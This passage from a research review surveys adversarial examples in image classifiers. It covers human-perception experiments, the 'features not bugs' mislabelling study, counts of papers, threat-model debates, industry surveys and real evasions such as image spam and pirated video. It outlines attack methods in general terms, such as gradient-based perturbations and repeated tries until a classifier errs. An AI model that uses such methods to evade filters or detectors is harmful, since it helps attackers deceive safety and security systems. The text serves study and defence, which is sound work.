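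People made more errors on the aligned perturbations than on the flipped ones. The difference was clear for the pets and vegetables and borderline for the spiders and snakes. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the aligned version. The effect was modest. Veerabadran's team, which included Elsayed, reports an experiment with the same group sizes as this one, probably using the same data, and estimates that the aligned perturbations raised errors by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control.

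In another condition, neither answer was right. A participant might see an airplane that the team had altered toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of categories, people picked the answer the team had intended more than half the time. This is better evidence of transfer than the extra errors, because damage to a picture cannot explain why people favor one wrong answer over the other. The preference was statistically significant among quicker responses but not among the slowest third.

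Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their pictures fool people only when time is short. They suggested that the brain's feedback connections might protect people. A later test that gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs complicates this, because the error rate was still 13.5% on the aligned pictures and 8.9% on the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, who ran the test, suspected that such strong changes partly cover the details that distinguish the two animals.

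Elsayed and colleagues also argued that an adversarial example need not be imperceptible, because a picture that changes people's answers must change what they perceive. That definition is reasonable for their purpose, but it does not explain what surprised readers in 2013, which was that a network could fail on a clear picture because of a change they could not see. The participants in this experiment saw pictures with visible changes for a fifteenth of a second.

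### Guessing the machine's label

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) introduced Mechanical Turk to these experiments. The two psychologists told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answers. They used other researchers' published images, including Nguyen's fooling images, the speckled digits of Papernot and colleagues, and Athalye's three-dimensional objects. None of these had been made with human vision in mind. In all eight experiments, with 1,800 people in total, each picture stayed on the screen until the participant answered.

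In the first experiment, participants each saw 48 patterned fooling images, each with the network's label and a random one. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second experiment replaced the random label with the network's second choice, so people had to decide, for example, whether a round golden blob was a "bagel" or a "pretzel". They still leaned toward the network's first choice. The results hardly changed in a version where participants saw 48 labels and were asked simply "What is this?"

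Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average. The table compares the two measures.

| Images | Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
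| Patterned fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | Guess the machine's label among 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned fooling images | "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | Match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
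| Speckled digits | Which other digit did the machine see? | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who matched the network twice counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the images. People can predict the network's labels to some extent, but Zhou and Firestone overstated the agreement when they called it "surprisingly universal".

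Dujmović and colleagues then tested why people agreed with the network. In one experiment, they took a fooling image of a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", and offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Across ten images, each with four similar-looking options, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network was more than 99% confident in its label against all 999 others. People seem to use colour or curvature to rule out labels that do not fit, which works only when the alternatives look unlike the network's label. The researchers picked the similar alternatives by eye to make the task hard, so the lower figure is not a neutral measure of agreement either.

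Another of their experiments bears on Goodfellow's argument. They chose 20 fooling images for which nearly all of ten networks agreed on the label. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a person choosing among similar-looking labels matched a network only about 10% of the time. Images that transfer between networks therefore need not transfer to people, and the networks resemble one another far more than they resemble people. Agreement between people and networks was also at chance for static that the team generated to fool two ImageNet networks.

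Most of these experiments concern fooling images, so they provide little evidence about the altered photographs of 2013. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda, even with only two labels to choose from. They attributed this to the limits of human eyesight, not to how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that limited eyesight cannot be the main explanation, since other attacks fool networks by changing an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly but ignore.

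### Small changes and unlimited viewing

The 2023 experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues came closest to the original pictures. They limited changes in pixel values to 2, 4, 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the smallest limit is of the same order as the changes in the ostrich panel. They also let people look at the images for as long as they liked.

A person who looks at such a picture for long enough simply names the object, so the team had to remove the obvious answer from the task. It showed two versions of the same photograph side by side, identical except for the perturbation, and asked which was more like a member of some category. If both are pictures of an omelette, the omelette gives no help in deciding which looks more like a cat. The three main experiments, each with nearly 400 people recruited online, differed in what they compared:

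- One set a cat photograph altered to look more cat-like to networks against the same photograph altered to look less so. People might have answered this by choosing the sharper picture.
- One set a photograph altered toward "cat" against a copy with the same perturbation flipped left to right. This equalises the strength of the changes, though they may not be equally visible.
- One set a photograph altered toward "cat" against a copy altered toward, say, "truck", and asked in some blocks for the more cat-like picture and in others for the more truck-like one. The pair stays the same while the right answer changes, so a general preference for one picture cannot produce the result.

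In all three, people tended to make the same choice as the networks, on average 3 to 7 percentage points more often than an even split. The effect grew with the size of the change and was still measurable at two steps.

At that size, in the third experiment, people chose the picture that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, while a network that the team had not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The human result is statistically reliable because many people gave many answers, but for any one person it means only about two choices in a hundred more than chance. Some participants may not have been paying attention, which would pull the figure toward 50%.

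The experiments therefore support the claim that small perturbations influence people's judgments slightly, but not that they fool people. Participants in a separate test made few errors when identifying a single altered picture, even with changes of 16 steps. The evidence that people give wrong answers comes from tests with brief flashes or much stronger changes, which found a few extra errors per hundred answers.

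Shalizi's premise that the changes make no difference to human perception is therefore false, as is the strict form of Goodfellow's claim that networks' adversarial examples do not affect us. Both were right that the same alteration changes a network's answer but not a person's. Veerabadran and colleagues took the shared direction of the effects as a sign that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural pictures, though networks give them far more weight.

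The direction also matters because both Google teams raised the possibility that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the face seem slightly more or less trustworthy. Neither team tested trustworthiness, and a lean found when people must choose between two versions of one omelette picture may not carry over to their opinion of a face.

### Networks trained on the wrong labels

If people barely respond to the patterns in a perturbation, the patterns might still be either noise that happens to upset networks or real information about the picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, devised a way to tell the two apart. Their framework treats a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, and for a choice between two categories it gives the right label y the value 1 or −1:

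> useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0
>
> robustly useful: E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

E is the average over pictures, and δ ranges over the small changes an attacker may make. A useful feature tends to indicate the right label, and a robust feature still does so after the worst of these changes. The features of interest are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not a person would notice it.

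The main experiment used the CIFAR-10 pictures, which fall into ten categories, and ran as follows:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another category, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly so that an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. File the altered picture under "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on nothing else.
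5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. When the team chose the false categories at random, the second network, trained on this set, still classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. If the perturbations were accidents of the first network, the second could have learned nothing from them about real cats.

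A stricter version followed a fixed rule that, for example, labeled every dog a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of real images correctly. On a reduced version of ImageNet, networks trained on the earlier and stricter versions scored 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively.

This result is the strongest evidence against the view that adversarial examples are artifacts. It also explains why separately trained networks make the same mistakes, which Shalizi's explanation could not do. Different networks learn the same fragile features because those features are in the pictures. In line with this, the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also misled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

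The result suggested that the "flaw" was a disagreement about which patterns ought to count. Ilyas and colleagues wrote that, for a classifier, a tail or ears are "no more natural" than any other equally predictive pattern; the preference for ears is human. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that the patterns do not come from noise in a particular training set, but leaves open whether people miss them because of poorer eyesight or because they cannot grasp patterns spread across a whole picture.

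Ilyas and colleagues did not test people, and they define "robust" by the size of a change rather than by what people perceive. The conclusion that people hardly use these patterns comes from the other experiments in this section.

#### Objections

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to check the work, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments with replies. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently rebuilt the mislabelling experiment and got the same result, so the comments are mostly about what the result means.

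In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh asked whether the perturbations might carry traces of ordinary, visible features. He found that such traces explain a little of the success with random labels, but found no sign of them in the fixed-rule version. The lower figure of 43.7% is therefore safer to rely on.

Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. These fit the view that adversarial examples are artifacts, since they exploit faults of one network. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a network's faults would not remove those. The reply is fair, though their paper's title suggests that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

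Eric Wallace showed that a new network can also learn from a model's ordinary mistakes, or from the labels the model gives to unrelated pictures. A trained model's labels evidently carry much of what it has learned, whether or not the pictures are perturbed. The MIT group replied that such knowledge helps with new photographs only if it concerns something real in them. This defends the claim that useful features exist, but it makes the adversarial pictures look less special, as one of several ways to pass features on. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer thought the focus on tiny changes was too narrow, and saw the result as one case of models' general tendency to rely on superficial correlations.

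Researchers still dispute what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting them overlap. On that account, some of the vulnerability comes from how a network stores its features, even when the features themselves are sound.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

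Recent comparisons of people and networks have mostly moved away from adversarial images. For *LAION-C* (2025), a test for models trained on very large collections of web images, 19 students saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 categories. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses about 83,000 human answers to pictures with twelve kinds of distortion, such as noise, rotation and loss of colour, to compare which categories people and networks confuse. The divergence it reports concerns networks such as GoogLeNet and VGG-19, which were already in use when adversarial images were new.

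*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) uses generated images that fall between two animals, such as an elephant and a rabbit, and measures where people and classifiers switch from one answer to the other. As with the choice between two omelettes, no answer is clearly right, but nobody designed these images to mislead a network.

Szegedy and colleagues assumed that people could not see their changes to images, and left readers to judge this by eye. A recent survey addresses that assumption. For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), researchers asked 330 people whether pictures had been altered, with changes of 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. They first showed an example of the smallest change, to make clear how hard it can be to spot. Participants who know that some pictures have been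 altered will look harder than a camera's owner would, so such a survey tends to overstate how visible an attack is in use.

Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which scans small neighbourhoods of a picture, with a self-attention network, which relates all parts of the picture to one another and relied somewhat more on shape. When participants saw a picture altered against each network, they tended to choose the self-attention version as more like the intended category, at a rate 10 to 13 percentage points above an even split. The difference was too small to be reliable when each network's pictures appeared in separate trials. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training networks to rely on shape through a sequence of visual experience modelled on human development. If networks come to rely on shape as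 people do, the changes that fool networks should become easier for people to notice, which would make hidden attacks harder even if the networks still made mistakes.

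## Paper counts, practitioner surveys and incident records

Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the hidden voice commands of 2016, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. In a reading guide he last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) said the list had more than 1,000 papers. When he stopped updating it in September 2025, it had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Researchers evidently did not treat the 2013 result as a passing curiosity. It is harder to establish how many of them studied it because they feared attackers, and whether that fear was justified.

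### Counting the papers

A research group at Waseda University in Japan has continued Carlini's list. The group trained a program on his entries to recognise similar papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. The group lists every new paper that the program scores at 40% or more. In a test, the program almost always ranked a paper from Carlini's list above one from outside it.

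*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) includes a separate count, based on almost all of the 612,495 papers found on arXiv for the previous ten years. A simple statistical program marked about one in sixty as possibly related to adversarial examples, and a language model then picked out 1,652 that seemed to be about defences. Biggio and Roli's survey and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) give smaller totals for shorter periods.

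| Source | Period | Papers | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Two years to December 2017 | More than 150 | Papers on the subject on arXiv |
| Carlini | Up to November 2019 | More than 1,000 | Everything on his list |
| *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* | Three years to 2021 | More than 400 | Papers at six leading venues for computer vision and machine learning |
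| *AutoAdvExBench* | Ten years to 2025 | Just over 10,000 | Papers possibly related to the subject |
| Waseda University | Up to September 2025 | 13,697 | Everything on Carlini's list |
| Waseda University | 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 2,806 | New papers that the program scores at 40% or more |

These totals use different rules, so they do not form a yearly series, but they clearly show a rise. Biggio and Roli's figure averages about 75 papers a year, while the Waseda program now finds more than 200 a month. Some of the increase must come from the growth of machine-learning research as a whole, which the totals are not adjusted for.

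The subject matter has also widened. The Waseda list for August 2026 includes papers on clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors, an idea that descends directly from the printed spectacle frames. It also includes papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules, and on backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model during training. One paper proposes that people seeking protection from face-swapping software alter their own pictures with imperceptible perturbations.

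These counts also include papers written with no attacker in mind. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) names several, including Elsayed's experiment with briefly flashed pictures and the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method. But it also cites seventy papers whose authors believe resistance to small changes makes a model more secure. These citations are better evidence of motive than any total, although Gilmer's group was looking for such papers and did not estimate their share.

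*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers cited in review articles on AI security. Both kinds were rare until about 2015. Attack papers pulled ahead around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It appears to narrow after 2022, but that may only be because review articles do not yet fully cover recent work.

The timing fits the idea that the first attacks on commercial services and through cameras drew researchers in, but the count covers AI security in general, and deep learning was spreading quickly for other reasons in the same years. The balance between attack and defence also varied by venue. In the 2021 survey, about 74% of papers at machine-learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% at computer-vision venues.

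### A definition with an attacker in it

By February 2017, the US Army had already paid for part of Papernot's research. That month, the AI laboratory OpenAI published a post called "Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples", which defined them as any inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed" to make a model err. Goodfellow, a co-author of the post, had coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, where it meant a small or imperceptible change to an ordinary picture. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the written version of a keynote lecture at a security workshop, he explained that he now preferred the newer definition, which does not require a small change or even an original picture.

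Goodfellow's example was a photograph he had taken of an apple in a mesh bag, which an advanced vision model gave the single label "material". He counted it as an adversarial example because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. Under this definition the attacker's intention matters more than the picture's appearance, so the term no longer implies anything about human eyesight.

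Not everyone who read OpenAI's post took it as a warning about attackers. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a blog post from the end of that month, recommends it as "excellent" and discusses it alongside the fooling images, the black-box study and the printed photographs. The blogger's stated reason for reading about them was that finding out what breaks a network is one way to understand it.

The security researchers Biggio and Roli complained that a growing number of papers wrongly dated the study of attacks on machine learning from 2014. They pointed to the spam-filter work of 2004 and to earlier experiments in which fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material fooled identity checks. Researchers had held a workshop on learning in the presence of adversaries at NIPS in 2007, and an annual workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio and Roli thought newcomers studying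 deep networks were rediscovering things this older field had already explored.

Goodfellow partly conceded the point in his lecture. He said that Biggio's group had published its attack on neural networks earlier in 2013 than Szegedy's paper, but he called the two concurrent work, citing the 2012 e-mail from Bengio. He also said that most deep-learning researchers had not cared before because, until about 2013, their models made so many mistakes on ordinary test pictures that one more kind of mistake was not interesting.

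Security researchers had viewed machine learning as a security problem for about a decade before the ostrich pictures, so the demonstrations of 2016 could at most spread that view to people who worked on deep networks.

In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations gave its first Test of Time award, for papers from its 2013 and 2014 meetings. ICLR (2024) named Szegedy's paper runner-up to *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling. The organisers wrote that as networks come into real use, people need to know when these networks "might behave in undesirable ways". They credited the paper with helping to start research on both attacks and defences. They did not mention its finding about random mixtures of units, which Lipton had taken for the main result in 2015. The award recognises influence on research, and the organisers did not claim that anyone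 had exploited the weakness.

### The search for a realistic attacker

In 2018, Gilmer, Goodfellow and two other Google Brain researchers published a paper with a colleague at Princeton. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit to the model, then looked for a real product or service that each might want to attack.

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Did they know of real cases? |
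|---|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | None that they found convincing | No |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter | Yes |
| Any input that a person would take for genuine | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition and guards | Presented as a scenario |
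| Any input that carries the required content | Spam, or malicious software that still works | Yes |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | Yes, as demonstrations on the iPhone X |

The attacker in the top row, from 2013, starts with a picture he did not choose and must leave it looking the same. Gilmer and colleagues agreed that subtlety often helps, since the attacker can deny what he did or go undetected for longer. But if the subtle change fails, he can make a cruder one or start from another picture. They concluded that many attacks benefit from an image that is indistinguishable from the original, but they could find none that required it.

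Nearly all the defence papers they surveyed nonetheless followed rules close to those in the top row. The usual attacker receives a random test picture x with the correct label y and looks for the most damaging change δ of limited size:

> δ_adv = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖_p < ε
>
> error under attack = E[ 1( f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y ) ]

L is the loss of the network f on the correct label, ‖δ‖_p is one of several standard measures of the size of a change, and ε is the limit on that size. The second line gives the share of test pictures that the network gets wrong after the attack. The 2013 search looked for the smallest change that works, whereas these rules fix the size in advance and measure how often a change of that size works.

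Gilmer and colleagues objected that a limit on changes to pixel values is a poor stand-in for what people notice. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes so many pixel values that it counts as a large change. They also objected to the examples researchers used to justify the limit. Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, cover it with a bag or hide it behind a picture of another sign, without knowing any machine learning. Stop signs also blow down in the wind, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

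They made similar arguments about other frauds. To avoid traffic cameras, a driver can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate. A forger who makes a cash machine misread a cheque leaves an image that contradicts the transaction, and a bank clerk who compares the two will reverse it. Goodfellow had suggested the cheque fraud to Popular Science in 2016, and two years later he co-authored a paper that considered ordinary forgery potentially more appealing.

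The stop-sign argument is a strong reply to the claim that attackers need invisible changes. It is a weaker reply to Athalye's fear of a sign that misleads only the car, because drivers would report a fallen sign but not one that looks normal to them. An attacker who wants to avoid such reports has some reason to make subtle changes, even though cruder methods are available.

Gilmer's group also described a "test set attack", in which someone submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Any model with a nonzero error rate is vulnerable. Many defences against small changes to pictures make a network less accurate on unaltered ones, which makes this attack easier. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects hot dogs in pictures, had already done something similar for fun, fooling it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

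To test the point, the group took the strongest known defence for handwritten digits, which other researchers had failed to break using the kind of change it was designed to resist. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle and kept trying new lines until the network misread it, which took a median of six tries. When they altered the background pixels and left the digit clearly legible, the network misread every digit.

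#### Goodfellow's disagreement and his lecture

Gilmer and colleagues thought that, when nobody knows what the attacker can do, a model that errs on more of the possible inputs is easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed in the paper itself, arguing that the number of errors usually matters less to security than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. The fast gradient sign method reaches only a tiny share of all possible inputs, yet on most undefended networks it finds an error almost every time. An attacker can therefore use it reliably, without having to submit random test pictures until one happens to be misclassified.

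The two sides are partly describing different attackers. Trying ordinary pictures suits an attacker who wants any mistake and can keep trying. An attacker who needs to get a particular photograph past a filter, such as the one of a rifle that Google's service failed to label, must change it, though the change can be visible if the recipients can still recognise what the photograph shows.

In his lecture a few weeks earlier, Goodfellow had been almost as critical of the standard rules as his co-authors were. He called the contest over small changes a "toy game" and, on a slide, "not a current, applied security problem". He compared it to the fruit fly in biology, a simple case that researchers study to learn about harder ones. The rules limited the size of the changes because a picture close to a labelled one can safely keep its label, and paying people to label every altered picture would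 be too expensive.

He had hoped that a method that won the toy game would also work against other kinds of attack. By 2018 this had not happened, because the best defences were trained directly against one kind of change and failed on others. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later tests had shown to be weaker than reported, and *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty by 2025. These failures show that the weakness is hard to remove, which is part of the case for seeing it as a security threat, but they do not show that attackers are using it.

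Goodfellow still described transfer between models as a particular concern for security, and he urged researchers to study "messy real problems" as well as clean ones. He also offered a way to decide whether a defence is worth using. One defence for ImageNet networks lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures and raised it on altered ones. By his figures, it would be worthwhile only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the pictures the network received, assuming that all mistakes were equally harmful. Few companies could say whether attackers supply anything close to that share.

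A later review, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), reached a similar view by considering working systems. It reported uncertainty about how the standard rules apply to vision models in use, and noted that attackers have methods besides adversarial examples.

### What companies knew and feared

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about how they protect their machine-learning systems. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. Most built their models with standard toolkits, ten used services such as those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and only two built everything themselves. The researchers warned that the sample included no start-ups and leaned towards security-conscious organisations.

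That leaning makes the findings more striking. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that most of the engineers and incident responders in the study lacked the skills to secure their systems. It also cites Boenisch and colleagues, who questioned 72 participants and concluded that practitioners know little about security and privacy threats because they put making the product work first.

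The organisations that Kumar's group interviewed worried most about attackers poisoning their training data, according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Such attacks are appealing because many companies train on data from outside. So even companies that took attacks on machine learning seriously were not mainly concerned with the kind that had made the 2013 paper famous.

Grosse, Backes and colleagues (2021) studied developers in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* and found that they often confused attacks on machine learning with unrelated security threats. The developers also thought about the security of whole workflows with many components, while most academic researchers study a single model. Considering the whole workflow is sensible because an altered picture harms a company only if the wrong label gets through every step after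 the model, including any human review.

Grosse and colleagues followed this with a survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They acknowledged that critics can call many of the situations in academic papers "rather artificial", but replied that researchers have not solved even these. They also cited 15 interviews with practitioners that found evidence of real but rudimentary attacks on AI systems.

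Practitioners who show little concern about adversarial images are not necessarily ignorant of the threat. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues found that the threat models academics study apply in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers have more access and information than they would. For example, a model that sorts a factory's own photographs receives no pictures from strangers, so it is less exposed than the models used by Clarifai or by makers of door cameras and cars.

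### What real attackers did

Biggio and Roli's history includes a campaign in which people altered images to get them past software. It began in 2005, eight years before the ostrich pictures, when spammers started putting their messages inside attached pictures, where text filters could not find them. Spammers sent large numbers of these e-mails in 2006 and 2007. Filter makers responded by storing signatures of known spam pictures and using software that reads text in images. The spammers then covered their pictures with random noise patterns, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

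Recipients could see the noise in these spam images and still read the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce one of the images and point out that the spammer composed it from scratch, so there was no original for it to resemble. Pirates who hide films from YouTube's copyright software also make visible changes, such as cropping the picture or placing the film inside a 360-degree video, and their viewers don't mind because they want the film.

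In July 2022 Kathrin Grosse opened a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany by presenting the results of a survey of practitioners. The discussion there led to a position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). A gradient is the direction that the search of 2013 and the fast gradient sign method calculate to change a picture efficiently. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that abundant evidence shows real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

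Apruzzese and colleagues based this on three case studies and a review of recent papers from leading security conferences. Their supplementary material includes screenshots of 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest. A phishing page imitates a real website to steal passwords, so its maker has to deceive both a person and a detector. Of the cases discussed here, phishing comes closest to one where an attacker would benefit from a change that affects the detector but that people don't notice.

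The claim about gradients also covers the black-box attack that Papernot's group used on MetaMind, because the attacker calculates gradients on the substitute model. But the claim is about evidence, which is uneven between fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of software that watches networks for break-ins, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the narrower statement that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such software. Outsiders cannot normally inspect or query these systems, so gradient attacks on them are especially impractical, while an image-labelling service that accepts uploads is much more exposed.

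Researchers may have overstated how well the attacks work even on commercial cloud services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but it found that attacks sent directly to these services did worse. It attributes the gap to several common mistakes in how researchers measure efficiency.

None of the real attacks that Gilmer's group or Biggio and Roli describe used a change to an image that people could not see. Such attacks might have gone unrecorded, since a company that found one wrongly labelled picture among millions would probably blame ordinary error. But spammers and pirates had years to adopt subtler methods, and visible changes were enough for them.

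Biggio and Roli advise designers to imagine likely attackers, simulate what they would do and fix the weaknesses before a system goes into use, rather than wait for recorded cases. They argue that someone who only reacts to known attacks will always be unprepared for a new one. This is a good reason to test a weapons filter against altered photographs even if nobody has yet tried to fool it that way. A designer who followed the advice would start with the cropping, noise and overlaid patterns that spammers and pirates have already used, and would test invisible changes as one further case.
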